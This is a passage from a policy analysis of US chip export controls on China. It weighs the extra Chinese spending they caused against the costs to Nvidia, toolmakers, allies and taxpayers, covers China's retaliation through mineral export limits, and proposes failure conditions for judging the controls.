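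Chinese chip suppliers need customers in order to improve. Toolmakers need factories that will risk wafers on an unproven machine, and chip designers need buyers who will accept a worse chip. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the government pressed companies to buy Chinese for decades, with disappointing results because foreign products were generally better. Once the controls made foreign supply unreliable, relying wholly on American tools also became risky, and buying Chinese ones reduced that risk. The controls protect Chinese suppliers much as a tariff would, except that a foreign government imposes them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* similarly concludes that the controls aligned Chinese organisations that had not been fully committed to replacing American technology.

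Beijing protects Chinese suppliers from foreign competition. Van Gerven (2026) cites reports that chipmakers must buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers to get approval for an expansion (*China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). Beijing also restricted imports of Nvidia's H200, though Semafor reported that Chinese companies still wanted the chip and some considered buying it on the black market.

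### Money that bought little

Cost imposition works best if the rival wastes its money, and China has wasted a good deal. Around 20% of the Big Fund went into real estate on the pretext of building a chip "ecosystem", according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls*. If that share applies to the fund's first round, it comes to about 28 billion yuan. In July 2022 the authorities detained the head of the fund, Ding Wenwu, and Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup. Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that had expanded with help from state money, went bankrupt when it could not repay its debts. In Wuhan, a start-up called HSMC promised a 128 billion yuan factory, ran short of money in 2020 and never sold a chip.

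Local governments have also duplicated one another's projects. In *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, Ho (2025) explains that local officials' careers depend on local economic performance, so each area tries to build a complete supply chain, whether or not it has any advantage in chips. Subsidised companies that could not compete nationally keep expanding and push prices down. Beijing has repeatedly warned against overcapacity and encouraged mergers. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* that the major Chinese toolmakers all had record revenue in 2025, but their gross margins shrank as they undercut one another.

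Not all of this is a loss to China. A price war hurts toolmakers but gives Chinese factories cheaper machines, and Ho credits local rivalry with producing several of the strongest companies, including the memory makers CXMT in Hefei and YMTC in Wuhan. What the money bought can also survive a bankruptcy. YMTC outlasted the collapse of its parent, Unigroup, which was one of its early owners.

The controls did not cause most of the waste, since the best-known failures began before October 2022. Those failures do suggest that China will waste part of any extra spending. The wasted share may be smaller now, because subsidised toolmakers have customers who need their machines.

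### What Chinese suppliers now make

The usual measure of progress is the localisation rate, the share of China's purchases in a category that comes from Chinese suppliers. Made in China 2025's 70% target for chips and its interim target of 40% by 2020 proved unrealistic and have since disappeared from official discourse, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*. For chipmaking tools, the most careful series of localisation rates is in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market research firm Yole Group.

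| Category | Chinese suppliers' share of the home market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 4% in about 2014; 20% in 2022; 30% in 2025 | Institute of Geoeconomics; CSIS for 2025 |
| AI chips | 50% in 2026 (forecast) | TrendForce, cited by CSIS |
| Chipmaking tools, lower count | 8% in 2021; 23% in 2025; 39% in 2030 (forecast) | Yole Group |
| Chipmaking tools, higher count | 25% in 2024; 35% in 2025 | Chinese industry association, cited by van Gerven |
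| Etching and deposition tools | Just over 40% in 2025 | van Gerven |

The two counts for chipmaking tools differ by about $6.6 billion of machines a year, based on the $55.9 billion market size in Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026). The lower count is more believable because it agrees with the Rhodium Group study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which finds that foreign toolmakers still have roughly three-quarters of the Chinese market.

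Even the lower count supports the argument about protected demand. The state had been providing money since 2014, yet the rate was only 8% in 2021, and it almost tripled in the next four years. Goujon and colleagues find that the leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China have shrunk by about 3% a year since mid-2024, while the top five Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown by 36% a year. Naura overtook Tokyo Electron and the American company KLA in late 2025. These gains came mostly in etching, deposition and other steps where Chinese machines were already nearly good enough. Lithography remains the weak point. Chinese scientists have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. ASML took more than a decade to go from a prototype to machines that factories used in volume.

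Memory chips are China's clearest success. YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. It went on the Entity List in 2022, turned to Chinese toolmakers for over half of its equipment, and had 13% of the world market in early 2026. The switch was easier because flash memory depends more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, and its share of world capacity has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024. Some of that growth came from the AI boom, as CXMT's Korean and American rivals moved factory space to high-bandwidth memory, which caused a shortage of ordinary DRAM and raised CXMT's revenue.

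Progress is slower in the advanced chips that the controls target. SMIC has not moved past 7 nanometres without losing yield, while TSMC and Samsung are shifting most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below. SMIC's output is still growing, though. SemiAnalysis put its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 80,000 in 2027. Goujon and colleagues estimate that this capacity could produce from 1.2 million to over 6 million Ascend processors in 2027, if there is enough high-bandwidth memory for them.

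Huawei could make many more chips and still fall further behind Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make five times as many AI chips in 2027 as in 2025, yet finds that the total computing power of Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. This implies that Nvidia's output will grow more than tenfold. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

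### A count of stock-market listings

TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, from September 2026, makes a popular version of the case against the controls. It relies on Morgan Stanley data published by the South China Morning Post. The bank classified 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. In 2026, 21 of the newly listed companies, about one in five, targeted a technology for which China depends on other countries, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of those 21, 19 were closely tied to the chip supply chain.

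These figures measure which companies sold shares, and that depends heavily on which were allowed to sell them. Caixin Global's *A New Gold Rush Begins in China's Hard Tech Sector* (2025) reports that the STAR Market reopened to companies without profits in 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted more listings by chip and AI companies, and an analyst in Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) credits official policy with supporting them. A chip start-up founded in 2018 that was unable to list in 2023 could have listed in 2026, which would raise the share even if no new companies had been founded.

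The increase is also small, at about eleven companies. If 21 companies were a fifth of the year's listings, there were about 105 listings, and at the 2022 rate roughly ten of those companies would have targeted a foreign dependence. A company can list in the hope of fixing a chokepoint, years before it does so. TechRadar suggests that China might no longer need American hardware, which is hard to reconcile with black-market prices for Nvidia servers of more than five times the American price. The listings are better evidence of diversion, because they show Chinese savings going into substitutes for foreign technology.

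### Open models built under constraint

When an input becomes scarce or expensive, inventors have more reason to find ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation, and it may have happened with computing. Chinese labs have become known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub "forked" language-model projects, meaning they copied a project to work on it themselves. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models.

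The effect on forks is lopsided but small, at about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. It is also hard to separate from other influences, such as the release of ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules and Chinese policy that had encouraged open collaboration since at least 2015. Jin and colleagues describe the pattern as an association and do not claim that the controls caused it.

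Induced innovation may still help explain why Chinese labs have kept up as well as they have. American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, yet Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only three to fourteen months since 2023. But Goujon and colleagues also credit smuggling, distillation and gaps in the controls. Open models are also a limited advantage for China, because American developers can use them too.

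### When a subsidy becomes an asset

The following example shows what decides whether forced spending pays off. Suppose a country needs the same quantity of chips every year and could buy them abroad for 100. It makes them at home instead, and they cost 200 in the first year. After that, the cost falls with practice:

**Cost in a given year** = 200 × (total output so far)^−b, where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

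Total output is measured in years of home demand and includes the current year. With a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. The country's gain or loss each year is the foreign price minus its own cost, multiplied by the quantity it makes. In one version, the country also exports at the foreign price from the fourth year, selling as much abroad as it uses at home.

| Learning rate | Exports | Foreign price | Gain or loss in year 10 | Total after ten years |
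|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Stays at 100 | +5 | −263 |
| 30% | None | Stays at 100 | +39 | +14 |
| 20% | From year 4 | Stays at 100 | +39 | −138 |
| 20% | None | Falls 10% a year | −57 | −612 |
| 30% | None | Falls 10% a year | −22 | −335 |

In the first case, the industry becomes competitive in year 9 but is still far from repaying its early losses. With faster learning, it repays them within the decade. In that faster case, the programme has still cost the country 154 after three years, and a strategist who checked at that point might have called cost imposition a success. Exports help because they bring in money and speed up learning. The example leaves out interest, which would make the early losses matter more, and the value of a supply that no foreign government can cut off, which would make them matter less.

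The foreign price matters most. If that price falls 10% a year, even the faster learner is still losing money after ten years, and its annual loss has begun to grow again.

This suggests that the answer differs across the industry. In AI chips, Nvidia is advancing quickly and China exports very little. Huawei's attempts to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia largely failed under the threat of American retaliation. That spending looks like a burden, at least for now. Spending on older chips is closer to the case in which exports help build an industry. China's share of world production of these chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, growing about twice as fast per year after 2023 as before. The controls may have contributed, since they led Chinese factories to buy more tools for older chips and fewer for advanced ones. If so, they steered some of China's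 money towards the part of the industry where it is most likely to pay off.

### Would the rival have grown anyway?

The best argument that the controls are building a competitor is that Chinese customers and developers are forming habits that will outlast the controls. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, points out that five years ago Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Chinese developers built their software around CUDA. Now Huawei has customers who might never have chosen it, and Chinese companies are building software, networking equipment and AI models around Chinese chips. Developers who have rewritten their programs for Huawei may not switch back if Washington eases the controls. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, argues that Huawei is more innovative today than before the United States tried to cut off its supplies. On this view, the controls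 delay China temporarily but create a permanent competitor. Castro is president of ITIF, which published Balbontin's report and whose supporters include corporations. He accepts that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to use less capable technology.

The best reply to the argument that controls build China's chip industry is that open trade builds competitors too. CSIS gives the example of Tesla, which helped develop a large electric-car supply chain in China. The same suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors, where most of its early Chinese employees reportedly work. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025) finds that newer Chinese companies took market share from foreign ones in every sector that Made in China 2025 targeted, including many that the chip controls did not cover. If China was going to build a chip industry anyway, the controls at least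 make it learn on worse machines. The United States could also reduce the value of what China has built. SMIC and CXMT depend on foreign tools that need regular servicing, and the MATCH Act, now before Congress, would press allies to stop servicing them.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether tight controls make China's chip production grow faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, shows how much depends on the answer. It estimates how many times larger American computing capacity will be than the computing available to Chinese companies in 2030, under two American policies:

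| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese companies renting from American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, with smuggling and unregulated rental closed off | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. But if the controls cause the fast growth, the relevant comparison is between slow growth under the looser policy and fast growth under the strict one. The American lead is fivefold in both cases, and under the strict policy China also has a chip industry that it would otherwise have lacked.

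## What do the controls cost the United States and its allies?

Cost imposition works only if the country imposing the cost loses less than its target. Most estimates of what the chip controls cost the United States start with the sales that American companies lost in China. The loss is smaller than those sales, because a company that loses a customer avoids the cost of making the product or may sell it to someone else.

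### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia publishes its revenue from customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. The annual figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), and the half-year figure comes from a later quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026).

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
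| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | 7% |

Even these figures overstate sales into China. In the quarter to July 2026, Chinese customers bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products, but licensed H200s came to less than $0.9 billion. Nvidia's worldwide sales of everything other than data-centre products, such as gaming chips, were only $7.2 billion. Much of the $7.9 billion was therefore probably data-centre equipment that Chinese-owned manufacturers built into servers for customers elsewhere.

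If Chinese customers had kept their 19% share, Nvidia would have sold them about $27 billion more in the year to January 2026. Two other figures are close to that. After Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia's pay plan automatically lowered its executives' top revenue goal from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag. The executives stood to gain from a lower goal, though they beat the original one anyway, as Nvidia took in $215.9 billion that year. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang put the Chinese opportunity at $50 billion a year, which is about $30 billion more than Nvidia sold there, but he was campaigning for looser rules.

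The H20 rule also left Nvidia with chips it had made for one market. In May 2025 it reported writing off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The following quarter, it reversed $180 million of the write-off after about $650 million in unrestricted H20 sales (Nvidia, 2025). Sales under the August licences were only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, so the government's planned 15% share would have been $9 million.

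AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also made a chip for China, the MI308. When that chip needed a licence too, AMD warned investors of up to $800 million in write-offs and later of $1.5 billion in lost sales for 2025.

### A chip sold to someone else

Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*, 2026). Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, roughly Nvidia's current margin. Losing a sale to a Chinese buyer would cost Nvidia $30,000 in profit if it had spare capacity, but almost nothing if another customer were waiting to buy the chip.

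The $27 billion in missing sales therefore cost Nvidia between nothing and about $20 billion in profit. The growth in its data-centre revenue suggests the low end. Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* shows that this revenue rose in every quarter after the H20 rule, from $39.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. American AI companies gain because they wait behind fewer buyers for chips.

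The low figure holds only if supply is fixed, which it is not over a few years. Nvidia orders capacity from its suppliers well in advance. Its commitments rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and it might have committed to more if it could have counted on Chinese orders. If AI spending slumps, the loss of its Chinese customers will also hurt Nvidia much more than it does now.

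### Toolmakers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

In late 2022 Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA told investors that the October rules would cost them $5 billion to $6 billion in sales over the next year or so. They avoided much of that loss because Chinese factories bought tools for older chips instead. China's share of Applied's sales rose from 27% in its 2023 fiscal year to 37% in 2024. Shipments of chipmaking tools from the United States to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The forecasts after the December 2024 rules were smaller, with Lam expecting to lose about $700 million in 2025 and KLA about $500 million.

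ASML and Tokyo Electron benefited from the same rush. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 29% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, then fell to 33% in 2025. Tokyo Electron made about two-fifths of its sales in China in the year to March 2025. Both have lost some business to the controls, but nobody knows how much. ASML has never been able to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. If Chinese factories had bought ten a year at €200 million each, ASML would have made €2 billion in annual sales from them, though it may have sold those machines to TSMC or Samsung instead.

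The larger risk for the toolmakers is permanently losing Chinese customers to local rivals, though the controls are only part of the reason for that shift.

### Does lost revenue mean less research?

Chip companies that oppose the controls argue that sales in China pay for the research that keeps America ahead. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* illustrates the argument with an imaginary firm that spends $400,000 before it makes anything, then $10,000 on each unit, which it sells for about $14,500. It earns $50,000 if it sells 100 units and loses $62,500 if export controls limit it to 75. If it also has to put 20% of its revenue into new research, it needs to sell 250 units to break even.

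ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) turns this into an estimate for the whole industry:

**Research lost** = China's chip purchases × American firms' share × portion of those sales lost × share of revenue spent on research

China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024. American firms supplied 50.7% of them and spent 17.7% of their revenue on research. At that rate, losing all of those sales would cut research by about $14 billion a year, a quarter of what the industry spends.

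| ITIF's scenario | Lost sales | Lost research | Lost jobs in the chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales to China | $77 billion | $14 billion | Over 80,000 |
| Half | $38 billion | $7 billion | Over 40,000 |
| A quarter | $19 billion | $3 billion | About 20,000 |
| A tenth (Entity List only) | $8 billion | $1 billion | Over 8,000 |

ITIF acknowledges that no government has adopted the first scenario. The model starts from 2024, when the controls were already in force, so it estimates the cost of further restrictions.

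The last step in ITIF's formula is weak because it assumes that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. ITIF calls this conservative because companies generally also cut the share of revenue they spend on research when revenue drops. But Nvidia's accounts show that when its revenue grew 65% in the year to January 2026, the share it spent on research fell from 9.9% to 8.6%, so its research spending grew more slowly than its revenue. Applied to the missing $27 billion, ITIF's ratio gives $4.8 billion of lost research and Nvidia's own gives $2.3 billion. Even the smaller figure is doubtful, because Nvidia isn't short of money for research. It reported returning $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, about four times what it had spent on research in the quarter before.

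Smaller chipmakers with thinner margins look more like ITIF's hypothetical firm, but they have shown little sign of harm so far. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher grouped the 30 companies in the main American index of chip stocks by what their managers had told investors about the controls, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each round.

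| Round of controls | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| October 2022 rules | 68% | 27% |

Schumacher doesn't claim that the controls raised research. The 2022 rules hit the companies that sell advanced AI chips, but the AI boom enriched those same companies, so the comparison can't show whether their research would have grown more or less without the controls. It does rule out a fall in research large enough to be visible despite the boom. The study ends before the H20 rule.

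Boston Consulting Group once estimated that American companies would lose about 8 points of world market share and 16% of their revenue under even a milder set of restrictions, according to CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*. That forecast has not held up well, since American companies still had 50.4% of the world market in 2024.

*Collateral Damage* summarises the best evidence of harm, which comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the October 2022 rules, affected American suppliers lost revenue, profits, bank credit and staff. They dropped Chinese customers, including some that the rules didn't cover, and did not find new ones elsewhere. Their shares fell by 2.5%, or $130 billion altogether. That sum is investors' estimate of what the lost future profits were worth, so it can't be added to a year's lost sales. The chip index later recovered, and the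 companies' capital spending held steady.

### Enforcement and compliance

BIS costs taxpayers roughly $200 million a year. Customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence agencies also work on chip smuggling, but their budgets don't show how much time they spend on it.

Companies have to check who their customers are, who owns those customers and now who rents computing from them. Finan estimated the cost of paperwork for the Cold War controls at half a billion dollars in 1985, and there is no good public estimate for today's controls. Fines for violations can be large. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, and the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the 25% H200 tariff on to customers. The tariff could have come to about $600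 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026. But fines and tariffs move money from shareholders to the US Treasury, so they don't make the country poorer.

Grzana argues in *Are U.S. export controls an effective policy for innovation?* that the US government bears most of the cost. She found that the controls raised the price of imported chips but lowered what customers paid for electronics, which is a good reason to doubt that American shoppers are paying. But price data don't measure the sales that Nvidia or Lam lost, so her result doesn't settle how companies and the government split the cost.

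### China imposes costs of its own

China can impose costs in return by restricting exports of the materials it refines. In July 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and radar. It produces about 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium. The early effect was mild. While Beijing was still approving licences, CEPA, a Washington think tank, described Chinese retaliation as limited. In December 2024, a day after the American rules on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that such a ban could cut American output by $3.4 billion. China suspended the ban a year later.

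China's controls on rare earths did more harm. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in strong magnets for electric motors and missiles. China refines around 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week.

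Not all of this can be attributed to the chip controls, because China was responding to the sweeping tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier. The tariff and chip disputes then merged. That July, Washington lifted its curbs on chip-design software to restore the supply of magnets. In late September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced far wider rare earth licensing, which covered foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each government suspended its new rule for a year, so China had got the United States to shelve an export control while spending very little.

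It also made its rivals spend. By early 2026 they had announced several large programmes to replace Chinese minerals:

| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon shares in, and loan to, the American rare earth miner MP Materials | $550 million |
| Project Vault, an American mineral stockpile | About $12 billion, mostly a public loan |
| Agreement between the United States and Australia | At least $1 billion from each |
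| European Union's RESourceEU plan | €3 billion |

These come to about $18 billion. The United States imported only $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, so on a naive count the cost-exchange ratio heavily favors China. The Pentagon also promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. If the market price were $60 a kilogram, each thousand tonnes would cost taxpayers $50 million.

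As on the Chinese side, not all of this money should be counted as a cost of the controls. The programmes cover many minerals besides rare earths, and much of the money is loans or stock that governments can sell. Some of the spending would have happened anyway, since China had already restricted Japan's rare earth supply in 2010 and the Pentagon had been funding MP Materials since 2020. Mines and magnet factories outside China are also worth having. China's restrictions also give its customers a reason to find other suppliers, just as critics say the chip controls do for Nvidia's customers.

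Beijing also restricts purchases of American chips. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the American memory maker. *Collateral Damage* says the ban probably contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that year, but memory prices had collapsed worldwide and the ban covered only the last few months of Micron's financial year. The lasting damage is clearer, since Micron now plans to stop selling server chips in China, according to ITIF. In the summer of 2023, Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower also failed because Chinese regulators did not approve it before the deadline.

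Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 are the largest case. The United States allowed each approved Chinese company to buy up to 100,000 of the chips, but by August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. Nvidia wrote off $400 million. American rules are no longer the reason for the missing sales, though Beijing might have been less determined to do without Nvidia if Washington had never cut China off.

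### Friction with allies

Washington wants its allies to restrict sales that their companies would like to make, which has caused disputes since the days of CoCom. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the resulting controls as uneven. Japan and the Netherlands control lists of technologies without naming China as the target, and unlike American rules, theirs don't cover goods that foreign companies make abroad. The United States can threaten to apply its own rules to their companies. In December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from one such rule because they had their own controls, but it did not exempt South Korea.

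The Netherlands has had the most expensive dispute. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to be exempt from the new American rule on subsidiaries. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers ran short within weeks. Honda cut production in North America and estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by about 150 billion yen ($1 billion). The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The American rule was only part of the reason for the seizure, as the Dutch had other concerns, including fears that the chief executive was moving technology to China.

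The controls expose South Korea through Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large share of their memory chips in China and need American tools to keep those plants running. For several years the companies had open-ended permission to bring tools in. The United States withdrew it at the end of 2025 and replaced it with one-year approvals, which make it hard to plan a factory that should run for ten years or more. Neither company has published what this costs.

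Japanese and American makers of chipmaking tools compete for the same Chinese orders, so each government suspects the other of wanting rules that favour its own firms. Tokyo also worries that China could respond to limits on tool sales by withholding minerals from Japanese carmakers.

### The bill by who pays it

The controls probably caused $6.4 billion to $17.9 billion of extra Chinese chip spending in 2025, before deducting what the new tools and factories are worth to China. If Nvidia could sell every chip it made despite the controls, the United States may well have lost less than that. If Nvidia could have made and sold more chips without the controls, its forgone profit alone could exceed $17.9 billion. The rows below can't be added up because some count sales and others profit, and because any lost research would come out of the lost profit and so be counted twice.

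| Who pays | For what | Estimate | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Profit on lost sales, year to January 2026 | $0–20 billion | How many more chips it could have made |
| Nvidia | Write-offs on H20s and H200s | About $4.7 billion after resales | Whether it can resell more |
| AMD | Lost sales, 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion | How much other customers made up |
| American toolmakers | Lost sales per year | $1–6 billion | How much sales of older tools made up |
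| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Lost sales | Unknown | What China would have bought |
| American chip research | Lower spending per year | $0–5 billion | Effects on smaller companies |
| US taxpayers | BIS's budget | About $0.2 billion a year | Costs at other agencies |
| Exporters | Compliance | Unknown | Almost everything |
| American users of gallium and germanium | Chinese export ban | Up to $3.4 billion | How much they got through other countries |
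| Users of rare earths | Shortages and shutdowns | Unknown | The chip controls' share of the blame |
| American, Australian and European taxpayers | Replacing Chinese minerals | About $18 billion announced | How much they would have spent anyway and will get back |
| Carmakers | Nexperia shortage | About $1 billion at Honda | Losses at other companies |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | Yearly approvals for tools, and lost memory sales | Unknown | Both companies' losses |

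## Should controls be judged by cost or by denial?

Nobody can yet say whether the controls have cost China more than they have cost the United States, which is a reason to ask whether cost is the right measure. The alternatives are denial, delay and dependence.

### The case for counting costs

Critics often cite smuggling as proof that the controls have failed, and the leaks are large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, about seven times the power of the three running buildings at Huawei's Horinger site. Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the difference is servers that travelled through other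 countries. Some are ordinary servers that anyone may sell, but those from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI servers.

Chinese companies' access to restricted chips is a serious failure if the controls are judged by denial, but if they are judged by cost, it depends on what the companies paid. A Chinese company that bought a B300 server at six times the factory price lost a great deal even though it got the chips, while one that rented the same chips in Malaysia at close to the world price lost almost nothing. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Cheap access therefore counts against the controls on either measure, while expensive access counts against them only if the aim is denial.

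Past controls have also come closer to imposing costs than to denying technology. CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that denial had slowed determined buyers of sensitive technology but rarely stopped them, and had spurred them to develop their own. In the early 2000s the US Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer chips. James Lewis of CSIS thinks this made China try harder to build a chip industry. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, doubt that the United States can keep the best chips from China indefinitely. They would settle for a lead that lasts long enough for American companies and alliances to build up other advantages.

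A cost test also counts American losses, which a denial test leaves out. In a US-China Business Council survey published in August 2026, 82% of member companies waiting for export licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order (*America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, 2026). The council's members want faster licensing, so the figure may be too high. But when another supplier is ready, refusing a licence costs China little, and the American company loses the sale.

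Higher costs can also widen America's lead in computing. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. That budget would buy a quarter as much computing at equal prices, but only about 16% as much at prices 60% higher, so the American advantage grows from 4 times to 6.4 times. The effect may be larger, because Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

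### The case against

Supporters of cost imposition can claim almost any outcome as a success. If China spends more on chips next year, they can say the controls are draining it, and if it spends less, they can say it has given up. If its new factories work badly, they can say it wasted the money, and if the factories work well, they can say it paid too much for them. If all of these outcomes count as success, officials can't use the results to decide whether to continue the controls.

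The claim is testable only if its supporters say in advance how much China would spend without the controls and how much its new factories would be worth to it. Existing estimates cannot settle the question afterwards, because the ranges for extra Chinese spending and for American losses are so wide that the cost-exchange ratio could be below zero or well above one.

An expensive programme can also succeed. If China spent the $1 trillion that Jimmy Goodrich thinks self-sufficiency would take, and succeeded, the controls would have imposed an enormous cost, but the United States would have lost its main source of leverage over Chinese AI. On a strict cost test, this might still count as a victory if the factories were worth less to China than it paid for them.

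Chinese labs may be held back by a shortage of advanced chips rather than of money. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on shipments of advanced chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him alongside a Tencent cloud executive who made a similar complaint in 2025. Both had an incentive to complain, but their account fits the earlier finding that the controls do much of their damage by preventing computing that would otherwise have happened, a loss that the formula for net imposed cost leaves out. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, warns more generally that without clear measures of success, analysts end up counting what is easy to count.

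Cost is a better test for rejecting a control than for approving one. Officials should drop a restriction that costs American companies sales and costs China nothing, but if a restriction costs China billions, they still need to know what China got for the money before approving it.

### What would failure look like?

*Hit It with Your Best Shot*, an April 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares 20 cases of American economic pressure, including embargoes, sanctions and technology denial, and draws nine principles from them. One is that officials need a "theory of failure", which sets out in advance the conditions under which they will accept that a campaign is not working. They also need a theory of victory, which states the goal and how pressure is supposed to achieve it, and a theory of restraint, which sets limits on what the United States should do. CNAS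 wants officials to review every campaign against all three each year and remove pressure where the review warrants it.

Setting failure conditions in advance would also have helped with the Cold War cases, where writers picked the successes in hindsight. No administration has published such conditions for the chip controls. The table lists possible ones that outsiders could check with the kinds of data already available.

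| Aim | The controls are failing if | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Chinese labs train leading models on chips that the controls forbid | Moonshot reportedly did so with Kimi K3 |
| Delay | Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than six months for a full year | A lag of three to fourteen months since 2023 |
| Cost | Computing on Chinese chips costs less than 1.5 times as much as on Nvidia's, or Huawei sells AI chips abroad at a profit | About 2.8 times as much; very few exports |
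| Dependence | Chinese suppliers keep gaining share at home while Washington allows sales | Forecast to reach 50% of AI chips in 2026 |

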